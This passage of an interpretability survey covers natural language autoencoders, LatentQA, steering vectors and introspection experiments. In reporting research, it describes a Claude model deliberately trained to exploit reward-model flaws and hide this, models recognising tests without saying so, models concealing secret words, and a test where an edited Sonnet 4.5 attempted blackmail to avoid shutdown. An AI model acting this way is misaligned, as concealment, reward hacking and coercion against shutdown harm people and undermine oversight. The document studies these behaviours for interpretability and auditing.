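Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the test itself. A good reconstruction shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, but a false text can be enough too. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "angry" for calm texts and "calm" for angry ones. The reconstructor would learn the reversed code and score just as high. The initial training on real summaries makes a complete reversal unlikely but doesn't prevent smaller errors of the same kind.

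*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness in the reward. Suppose one description fits activations that are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another fits activations that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For both, the best single guess is 0 and its average squared error is 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward. The paper's method instead scores how well a description predicts the full distribution of possible activations. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this method kept descriptions as informative as the original reward did, and invented claims increased more slowly.

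*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. A claim that passes might still describe something the model doesn't use later.

### Asking questions instead

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a reader model to answer questions about an activation. The training data come from conversations in which a known instruction determines what the assistant will do. In one example, a user tells the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The reader model receives an activation from this conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics.

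Researchers can therefore ask directly about what interests them, while an NLA's output may never mention it. But LatentQA can learn only from examples whose answers are already known, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained readers on the LatentQA data and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. When they asked why an assistant had responded as it did to a request about electronic locks, one reader gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. To ask about the user's native language, a researcher would already have had to suspect the cause of the Russian replies.

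The two methods can be combined. Readers that started from an NLA's verbalizer did better than readers that started from the ordinary model. Starting from a model trained to reproduce the text just before the activation was simpler, often worked about as well, and took less compute.

An audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku compared NLAs with SAEs. Developers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA could find it without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help because they had features for single habits but none for the idea that connected them.

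NLAs take far more compute than the other methods. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so reading every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens. A probe needs one dot product per activation, and the Jacobian lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer before the unembedding.

### Telling a reading from a guess

A description of an activation may indicate that the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers can't look up what the model really represents, but they can change the situation and see whether the description changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests. In 10 of 16 real tests, more than 5% of responses were counted, and in seven of those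 ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the share of responses counted or left it unchanged. These controls support comparisons between situations, but a share of 20% doesn't mean that the model considers a test 20% likely.

An activation almost certainly identifies its prompt, so a capable verbalizer could also, in principle, infer things that the original model never worked out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the whole text would probably do well on all five of their tests with known answers. One control is to substitute a different activation and keep everything else the same. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this with a fixed list of candidate phrases, whose ranking should change with the activation.

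An NLA can also be tested on models it was not trained on. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Training the NLA on such differences helped it find the word in models it had not seen, so it had done more than memorize the secret words used in its training.

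An SAE or NLA could reconstruct an activation well and still lose the part that later layers use. An NLA with a score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a small share of the variance can matter a lot. The verbalizable part of Sonnet's concept vectors held only 6–7% of their variance but had most of the effect on what the model named. To check a reconstruction for this kind of loss, researchers can replace the activation with it during the forward pass and compare the output. They can also edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

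Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried such an edit on the rhyme about the starving rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Then they added the difference between the two to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line on "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Directly replacing Opus 4.6's activation with the rebuilt one had no effect.

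A successful edit can have more than one explanation. Swapping "France" for "China" might change the answer about a capital only because the vector for "France" resembles the one for "Paris". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a margin of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer. In Nanda's replication on Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better, so that experiment couldn't rule out that the concept swaps worked only because the vectors were similar.

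Editing an activation can also change the text the model writes, which makes the edit's effect harder to interpret. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 has the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. It did so in none of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped keep the model from blackmail. Nanda points out that the edit may also stop the model from writing such words, and that having written them affects what it does next. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the internal representation from the effect of the missing words.

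## Why does changing an activation change what the model writes?

Each layer computes its output from the residual-stream vector it receives, and nothing in that vector marks which component wrote which part. So if a researcher adds a vector to the stream, later layers process it as they would if an attention head or a neuron had added it.

In the small example with a width of 2, the final vector is (2, 1). Token A has a logit of 2 and token B a logit of 1, so A has a probability of 0.73. Adding (−1, 1) changes the vector to (1, 2), which lowers A's probability to 0.27. This edit cancels the MLP's output of (1, −1), so the probabilities are the same as if the MLP had added nothing.

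### How much does a logit change?

That edit came just before the unembedding, so each logit changed by the dot product of the added vector with the token's column. An edit at an earlier layer also changes what the layers above it add. For a small edit, we can estimate the total effect on the logit of a token y:

change in logit ≈ m (g · v)

Here v is the added vector and m is its strength. Each entry of the gradient g is the change in y's logit per unit of change in the matching entry of the activation. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) uses the same estimate for many logits at once by stacking their gradients into a Jacobian. It computes the Jacobian for particular texts, while the Jacobian lens averages it over ordinary texts.

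Suppose we make the edit before the MLP, where the vector is (1, 2). The MLP's single neuron adds (0.5, −0.5) times the second entry, as long as that entry is positive. The gradient is (1, 0.5) for A's logit and (0, 0.5) for B's. Adding (−1, 1) therefore changes A's logit by −0.5 and B's by 0.5, so both end up at 1.5 and each token has a probability of 0.5. The same edit put B ahead when we made it after the MLP, but here the neuron cancels half of the edit's effect on the gap between the logits.

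The estimate is exact here because the neuron stays active. If we add (0, −3) instead, the second entry becomes negative, so the neuron adds nothing and A's probability rises to 0.88. The formula incorrectly predicts that both logits fall by 1.5 and A's probability stays at 0.73.

The formula also shows that many different vectors have the same effect, because adding a vector at right angles to the gradients leaves the logits unchanged, to a first approximation. Forty multiple-choice questions with four answers each give 160 gradients. Qwen2.5-7B has a width of 3,584, which leaves at least 3,424 dimensions in which an edit can vary freely. Tan and colleagues computed directions that raise the logits of correct answers in models that underperformed because of a prompt or fine-tuning. These directions were nearly perpendicular to the ones they got from averaging activations, with a median cosine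 of about 0.05, but both kinds improved the answers in several of the models. A vector that changes a behaviour may therefore not be the direction the model uses for it.

### How an edit reaches later tokens

An edit at a prompt token changes the keys and values that later layers store for that token in the KV cache. Every later token can attend to these, so the edit can affect what the model writes even if the researcher makes no further edits.

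An edit can also affect later output through the text it has already changed. If it makes the model write "terrible" instead of "excellent" in a restaurant review, the new word enters the bottom layer at the next step like any other token. The rest of the review will then probably be negative even if the edit is removed. To measure this effect separately, a researcher can give the text written with the edit to the unedited model and look at its next-token probabilities.

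In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed Claude models' activations while keeping the text the same. The models read a sentence and were asked which word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the reply. When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the earlier sentence, the model more often said it had meant the word. In one case it made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind.

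The text before that answer is the same in both runs, so only the keys and values can carry the effect forward. A vector for the matching word reduced the denials more than a vector for an unrelated word did. Adding the matching vector after the reply, on the question of whether it was an accident, had no similar effect.

### Making a steering vector

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to activations to change what a model writes. The usual way to make one is to run the model on examples with some property and examples without it, then subtract one average activation from the other:

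v = (mean with the property) − (mean without it)

h′ = h + m v

Subtracting one set's average activation from the other's removes whatever the two sets have in common. For example, suppose cheerful texts about weather and food have the activations (3, 5) and (3, 1), while gloomy texts about the same topics have (1, 5) and (1, 1). The averages are (3, 3) and (1, 3), so the steering vector is their difference, (2, 0). The second entry, which depends on the topic, cancels out. If all the cheerful texts had been about weather and all the gloomy ones about food, the vector would have been (2, 4), and adding it would also have pushed the model towards weather.

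In 2023, Turner and colleagues showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough to steer a model. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to GPT-2 XL's activations while it continued a sentence, which made the continuations more affectionate. Contrastive activation addition, a later version of the method, averages the differences from many pairs. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes, the researcher makes each pair from two copies of a multiple-choice question, appending the answer that matches the target behaviour to one and the answer that doesn't to the other. The two texts differ only in that last token, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what they have in common.

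*Persona Vectors* (2025) automates the procedure for character traits such as a tendency to flatter the user. A language model takes a short description of a trait and writes instructions that encourage it, instructions that discourage it, and questions that might bring it out. The persona vector is the average activation over replies that show the trait, minus the average over replies that don't.

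### Which activations to average

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much steering depends on the text and position the activations come from. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B towards goals such as mentioning coffee or using many emojis. They counted a reply as a success only if it met the goal and was still readable. For each source of activations, they tried several layers and strengths and reported the best result.

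| Text used to make the vector | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

The best vector for making the model write emojis came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. Answers full of emojis were among the worst sources. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector represents what the model is about to do, not what the text already contains. This makes sense because the model computes the next token from the vector at the last position. At the end of an answer, the model uses that vector to predict what comes next, which may be only the end marker.

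The researchers got even better vectors from prompts that combined an instruction with examples and stopped just before the target. For a vector about dogs, one such prompt ended with "I feel less stressed with my". They also subtracted the activation for the final question and unfinished answer alone, which left the part of the vector that the instruction and examples added. The persona vector study reached a different conclusion about which texts to use, but it covered only a few traits.

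The researcher must also choose where to add the vector. If it is added at one prompt token, its effect reaches later tokens through the cache, while adding it at every generated token renews the effect at each step. Ye and colleagues added their vectors only during generation. Researchers often choose a layer near the middle of the model, because an edit near the top leaves few layers to respond to it, and an edit near the bottom may come before the model represents the property in the same form.

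The right strength for an edit depends on the length of the activation, because each block normalises its input. With normalisation, adding (−1, 1) to (2, 1) lowers A's probability from 0.65 to 0.35. Adding the same vector to (20, 10), which is ten times as long, lowers it only from 0.65 to 0.63.

### Why strength works, up to a point

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) measured how the effect of steering changes with its strength in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. It compared the probabilities of two matched answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. As steering grew stronger, the log odds of one answer over the other first changed in proportion to the strength, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. The paper used the total probability of the two answers to measure whether the model could still do the task. This total was highest near zero strength and fell as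 the strength grew in either direction.

The straight part of the curve is what the first-order formula predicts. The log odds of two tokens are the difference between their logits, and each logit changes by about m (g · v). To describe the whole curve, Xu and colleagues add a factor for how well the later layers can still process the edited activation:

log odds = (β + a m) D(m) + b

Here β depends on the original activation, a measures how well the steering vector lines up with the preference, and b is a constant. D(m) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the edit grows. With β = −1, a = 0.5 and b = 0, the positive review starts with a 27% share of the two answers' combined probability. At strength 4, with D still equal to 1, its share is 73%. At strength 8, its share is 95% if D is still 1, but 71% if D has fallen to 0.3.

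Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to strong edits pushing activations outside the region they occupied during training. That region is only a small part of the space, and training did not optimize the later layers to work well outside it. A moderate edit keeps the activation in or near the region. The equation fitted the measurements closely in most tests, but it has up to nine adjustable numbers, six of them for the shape of D, so a good fit is only weak evidence for this explanation. The initial straight line is better supported because it follows from how the model computes logits.

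Instead of computing a steering vector from averages, researchers can keep the model's weights fixed and train the vector so that adding it makes the desired answers more likely. Xu and colleagues scored Gemma 2 9B's replies out of 2 for how well they expressed a requested concept. The unedited model scored 0.48, a vector from averages scored 1.16, and one trained on example answers scored 1.70. Their own method, which trains the vector to widen the gap between the two matched answers while keeping both likely, scored 1.85.

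### Neurons and weight edits as steering

Adding the same vector at every position has the same effect as giving a layer an extra bias. Xu and colleagues therefore treat steering as a small change to the model's weights. An ordinary weight edit also adds to the activations, but what it adds depends on the text.

In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, by writing a program that changed some of the smaller model's MLP weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that this edit was equivalent to steering, although many readers had taken it as a sign that language models can work out directly what a network's weights should be. Astra found that the small model often got stuck in loops. It wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, used them to compute a direction for looping,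 and built that direction into the MLP output matrices.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector with a gate, because it adds a fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the text.

| Source of the change | What it adds to the activation |
|---|---|
| Steering vector | m v |
| Astra's weight edit | (s · h) v, where s is a fixed vector and h is the current activation |
| Neuron in a SwiGLU layer | SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x) × w_down |

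If later layers respond to an added vector as they would to a neuron's output, a neuron's output vector should also work as a steering vector. In the worked example, the neuron added 2.64 × (0.5, −1) in response to the text. A researcher can add the same vector while the model processes a text that leaves the neuron's gate closed.

Shone and Dunlap tested this in open models. They selected neurons using the passages that activate them, automated descriptions, and Jacobian-lens readings of their output vectors. The vectors changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did, although finding them required no training or labelled examples. This is good evidence for the basic mechanism, because the model itself adds these vectors to the stream when it processes ordinary text. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which may help explain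 why a steering vector doesn't have to be added at one exact layer.

### Steering along a curve

Adding a fixed vector moves an activation in a straight line, which causes problems for properties that the model represents along a curve. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, so an activation there represents any day only weakly. The midpoint of the shorter arc lies between Tuesday and Wednesday and is still at distance 1 from the centre.

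*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares curved and straight paths between activations in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with successive points from one day to another, either along the curve or along a straight line. The most likely answer moved through the days in order on the curved path. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

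They found the same contrast for months, letters and ages. Across the four tasks, the probabilities along a straight line were about 2.8 times as far from the unedited model's probabilities as those along the fitted curve. The researchers also started with a natural sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve better than a straight line (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). For ages, the match to the curve was weaker, but still better than the match to a straight line (0.47 against 0.24).

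To use this method, a researcher has to know the order of the values and collect examples of each, which is easy for weekdays but harder for a property such as politeness. Curvature matters less for a short move, because a small piece of a curve is nearly straight.

Adding the same vector to an activation at different strengths can have unexpected effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but produce an unrelated behaviour when added together.

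This is possible because a neuron that stays inactive at strength 2 can dominate the output at strength 6. But the vectors were trained to have these odd properties, so the experiment shows that such vectors exist, not that they are common. Hewitt sees no reason to think vectors computed from averages are more natural than trained ones, and recommends testing what an edit does instead of inferring it from the direction's usual meaning.

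### Can a model detect that someone has edited it?

Nothing marks an added vector as foreign, so a model might be unable to tell that one was added. Lindsey tested this in experiments first published in 2025. The vector for each word came from the same "Tell me about" prompts that Gurnee and colleagues later used for Sonnet's concept vectors. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply.

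A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the report before mentioning the concept. The order matters because an edit also changes what the model writes. If the model has already written about amphitheatres for no reason, it can infer from its own words that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the vector was injected at a suitable strength and at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The model usually reported no injection when the vector was too weak, and often just talked about the concept or wrote garbled text when it was too strong. Sometimes it denied the injection while showing its effect. For example, it replied "I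 don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" when given a vector for "ocean".

To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey added them while the model answered unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this gave it a chance to mention the concept. When the prompt invited it to name a concept whether or not it detected a thought, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

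In a separate test, Lindsey added a concept vector at the tokens of an unrelated sentence. Claude models could sometimes both name the concept when asked what word they were thinking about and copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. So an added vector can influence an answer without destroying the information already there.

Opus 4.1 also reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, but these had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in the main test. The model may therefore be detecting only that an activation is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the main experiment in open models and scored detection and naming separately. The models could detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify the concept, and they often gave common words instead. Their answers also depended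 heavily on the wording of the prompt, although some ability to detect injections remained after controlling for this.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that an open model's answers carried more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, up to 1.66 bits out of a maximum of 3.17. Prompt wording also mattered. Providing a document about introspection helped a Qwen model with 32 billion weights but reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%.

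*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections and asks what this detection consists of. A model might represent its own internal state, or it might respond to an irregularity in its activations and then report that response. Either process could produce the same answer in Lindsey's test. Lindsey doesn't claim to have found the mechanism, and says it could be shallow and specialised.

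*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light fine-tuning raised a model's detection of added vectors to 95.5%, with no false alarms. The fine-tuned model also named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in its training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that this training may create a mechanism for this one task, so the result doesn't establish what the original model could do. The result does show that an added vector can leave enough of a trace for later layers to detect and usually identify it.

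## When does changing an activation fail or do damage?

An edit can leave a behaviour unchanged, change it in the wrong direction, or damage abilities the researcher meant to preserve. The simplest way to do damage is to make the edit too large.

### Why strength has a limit

Every block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so a large edit shrinks everything else in that copy. Suppose the vector at some position has length 10, and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 30. The sum has length √(10² + 30²), or about 31.6. Normalisation scales it back to the standard size, which leaves the original content at 10/31.6, or 32%, of its former size. An edit of length 5 would leave it at 89%. With a large enough edit, the next block's input is almost entirely the added vector, regardless of the text, and the model's writing degrades.

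Strong edits would cause problems even without normalisation. Suppose a researcher steers towards cheerfulness when the next word could be "wonderful" (with a logit of 0), "good" (2) or "bad" (3). Each unit of steering strength adds 2 to the logit for "wonderful", 1 to the logit for "good" and nothing to the logit for "bad".

| Strength | "wonderful" | "good" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.705 |
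| 1 | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| 2 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that most tokens in a simplified model become more likely and then less likely as steering strength increases. For example, "good" becomes more likely at first, then less likely as "wonderful" replaces it. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and reads only texts about a single concept. Tokens that fit the target concept peak at higher strengths than other tokens do, so at some strengths the target words are likely but a few words haven't yet made the rest unlikely. The peaks also differ between texts, so no single strength is best for every prompt. Tests on eleven language models matched these predictions.

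### How much ability does steering cost?

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how strongly one can steer a model while keeping its loss of ability within a fixed limit. Raj used contrastive activation addition on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights to steer seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, both up and down. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss on three multiple-choice tests within the limit, then checked that strength on new questions.

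| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 (77%) |

To pass, an edit had to change the model's behaviour and preserve its accuracy. At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 edits still changed the behaviour, but most failed on accuracy. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since a one-point loss in accuracy is hard to rule out with 1,500 questions or fewer per test.

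Edits that passed these three tests still harmed other abilities. At the strengths chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average. Raj used only 64 of these problems, so most of the individual drops could be due to chance. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and rose most where the edit was large relative to the residual stream.

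Edits that work on multiple-choice questions can also fail when the model writes freely. A judge model scored open-ended answers from 0 to 4. Steering raised the flattery score from 2.29 to 2.77 or lowered it to 1.35, as intended. But the score for made-up information rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether steering was meant to raise or lower it.

### How steering disturbs attention

To solve a school mathematics problem, a model has to find the right numbers in the prompt, and steering can draw its attention heads away from them. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in a kind of steering that adds a vector r to a head's queries instead of to the residual stream. With strength m and keys of 128 numbers, the score at position j changes by

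m (r · kⱼ) / √128.

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attention weights stay the same only if steering changes the score at every position by the same amount. The small example head had scores of 2, 0 and 0, and gave the first token 79% of its weight. If steering changes these scores by −1, 1 and 0, they become 1, 1 and 0, and the first token's weight falls to 42%.

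In ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of text, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering moved attention from these tokens to the others, and stronger steering moved more. In one case, a steered model wrote that a problem didn't give the cost of a pizza, although the problem stated it.

Query steering works only by changing attention, so blocking every change in attention would also block the steering. When the researchers removed from r the directions in which keys vary most, the steering effect largely disappeared, even when those directions accounted for only 20% of the variation. Their own method, SKOP, removes only the main directions in which the keys of the tokens a head attends to most differ from the keys of the other tokens. Steering can then still shift attention among the important tokens. SKOP makes this correction only in the 20% of heads where steering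 is most likely to draw attention away from important tokens.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B include a truthfulness score, which steering was meant to raise, and scores on two ability tests, averaged over four steering tasks.

| Method | Truthfulness | School mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| Residual-stream steering | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 |
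| Query steering with SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

The losses without SKOP are much larger than Raj's, probably because the researchers here chose the steering strength with the greatest effect and set no limit on the damage. SKOP also helped with long texts. When the model had to find a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens, its accuracy was 98% without steering, 73% with query steering and 88% with SKOP.

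This explanation may not fully apply to residual stream edits, which change the queries, keys, values and MLP inputs at once. Disturbed attention may therefore cause only part of the damage.

### Why a vector works on some inputs and not on others

In 2024, Tan and colleagues reported that a steering vector that works as intended on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun looked for the cause, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality.

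One predictor of whether steering will work is how well the training examples agree. A steering vector is the average of the differences between paired examples, and an average can hide disagreement. Two pairs with differences of (2, 0) and (2, 0) give the steering vector (2, 0). Two pairs with differences of (5, 0) and (−1, 0) give the same vector, but it points the wrong way for the second pair. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions.

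The other predictor is how well the steering direction separates examples that show the behaviour from examples that don't. If the two groups overlap heavily along that direction, moving an activation along it doesn't clearly take it from one group to the other.

A researcher can compute both measures before steering anything. Because both describe a whole set of examples, they can indicate that a behaviour is hard to steer, but not which inputs will go wrong.

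Braun also tried seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that failures depend mostly on how the model represents the behaviour. Braun concludes that, for some behaviours, a single direction is too simple an approximation.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

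Users can often get the same effect without changing activations, by asking for it in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0.

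| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which trains small added matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to both detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but its direction was among the worst for steering.

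Some steering methods have since caught up on this benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA's score when researchers use labelled examples to choose and name the features. A newer method, A-PSR, adds trained vectors at every layer, adjusts their strength for each token, and scores higher than prompting.

However, the *AxBench* score covers only two kinds of side effect. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues introduced SteerScope in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* This suite of 15 measures also covers areas such as knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two models. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more damage on average. In the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept score by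 1.30 points out of 2, while the other measures got worse by an average of 12% of their range. Methods that trained the edit generally did less damage for the same effect than methods that computed it from averages.

The damage often grew when prompts were in languages other than English. With a vector computed from averages, the smaller model's concept score rose by 0.31 points both for English prompts and for prompts in other languages, but its fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the other languages. Weak edits sometimes improved abilities they weren't aimed at, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's representations of different concepts are entangled.

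These results come from two fairly small models released in 2024, and the comparison depends on how much weight each kind of damage is given. Steering still offers finer control over strength than prompting. Researchers also have to edit activations to find out which one causes a behaviour, since a prompt changes many at once.

### Could a prompt have produced the edited activation?

Adding a vector to an activation almost certainly produces one that no prompt could produce, according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026). The function from prompts to activations is not surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every possible activation, because there are only countably many prompts, while activation space is continuous. The prompts therefore produce scattered points, and adding a vector to one of these points will almost never land exactly on another.

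Researchers compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations, so these vectors aren't random. Mishra and colleagues therefore adapt the proof that different prompts almost certainly give different activations, keeping its assumptions about the model and its training. They apply it to the distance between an edited activation and another prompt's activation, and show that the probability of an exact match is zero for real steering vectors too.

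The proof also assumes that the steering vector comes from at least two prompts on each side. With a single pair, an exact match is possible. For example, if the vector is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", adding it at strength 1 to the activation for "Hate" gives exactly the activation for "Love". But even if a vector is built to force a match at one position, the activations almost certainly won't match at the next.

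The theorem covers only exact matches. It would hold even for a steering vector a billionth as long as the activation, although such an edit would hardly affect the output. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. In practice, the important quantity is the distance between the edited activation and natural ones, which has to be measured.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether any prompt could produce the edited activations in three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion weights. SipIt, the algorithm that recovers prompts from activations, found no matching token, even at the first position. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour. The researchers also tried prompts with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With enough examples, the model behaved similarly to the steered model, but its activations were further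 from the steered ones than without any examples. This is weaker evidence, because a long series of examples also changes the activations in many other ways.

So if a model does something after an edit, there may be no prompt that would make it do the same. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes attempted blackmail after researchers removed its representations of being in a fictional scenario, but it might not do so without the edit, even if it finds the prompt realistic. The theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the same behaviour, though, since different activations can lead to the same text.

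Patching is less prone to this problem because the inserted activation comes from a real run. But that activation and the rest of the grid may still form a combination that no prompt produces.

### Does a successful edit reveal the model's own representation?

To a first approximation, adding a vector at right angles to the logits' gradients does not change the logits. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) conclude from this that infinitely many steering vectors would produce the same behaviour, so nobody can work out from a model's behaviour which one represents a concept.

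This argument works only if the edit is small enough for the approximation to hold and the vector has no effect on any logit. Each token in the vocabulary has its own gradient, so in principle every direction could affect some logit. The gradients also differ between prompts, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B are inert, but they measured how activations vary across 200 prompts, not how the output responds. With one activation per prompt, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 of the 4,096 dimensions, even if the model uses the rest.

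Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, that quite different vectors can produce similar trait scores without producing the same output. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, and the trait scores of the resulting texts hardly changed. But in the Qwen model they tested, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as steering itself had.

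A vector that makes a model more polite therefore may not be the one the model uses to represent politeness. Testing more specific predictions narrows down the possibilities. Swapping "spider" for "ant", for example, had to produce a particular change in the number of legs the model computed later. Each additional prompt or question for which a vector must produce the right answer rules out some alternatives.

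### What controls does a steering claim need?

The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length. If the random vector changes the behaviour as much as the steering vector does, the effect isn't specific to the concept. But two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore adjusted each vector's strength until all of them changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

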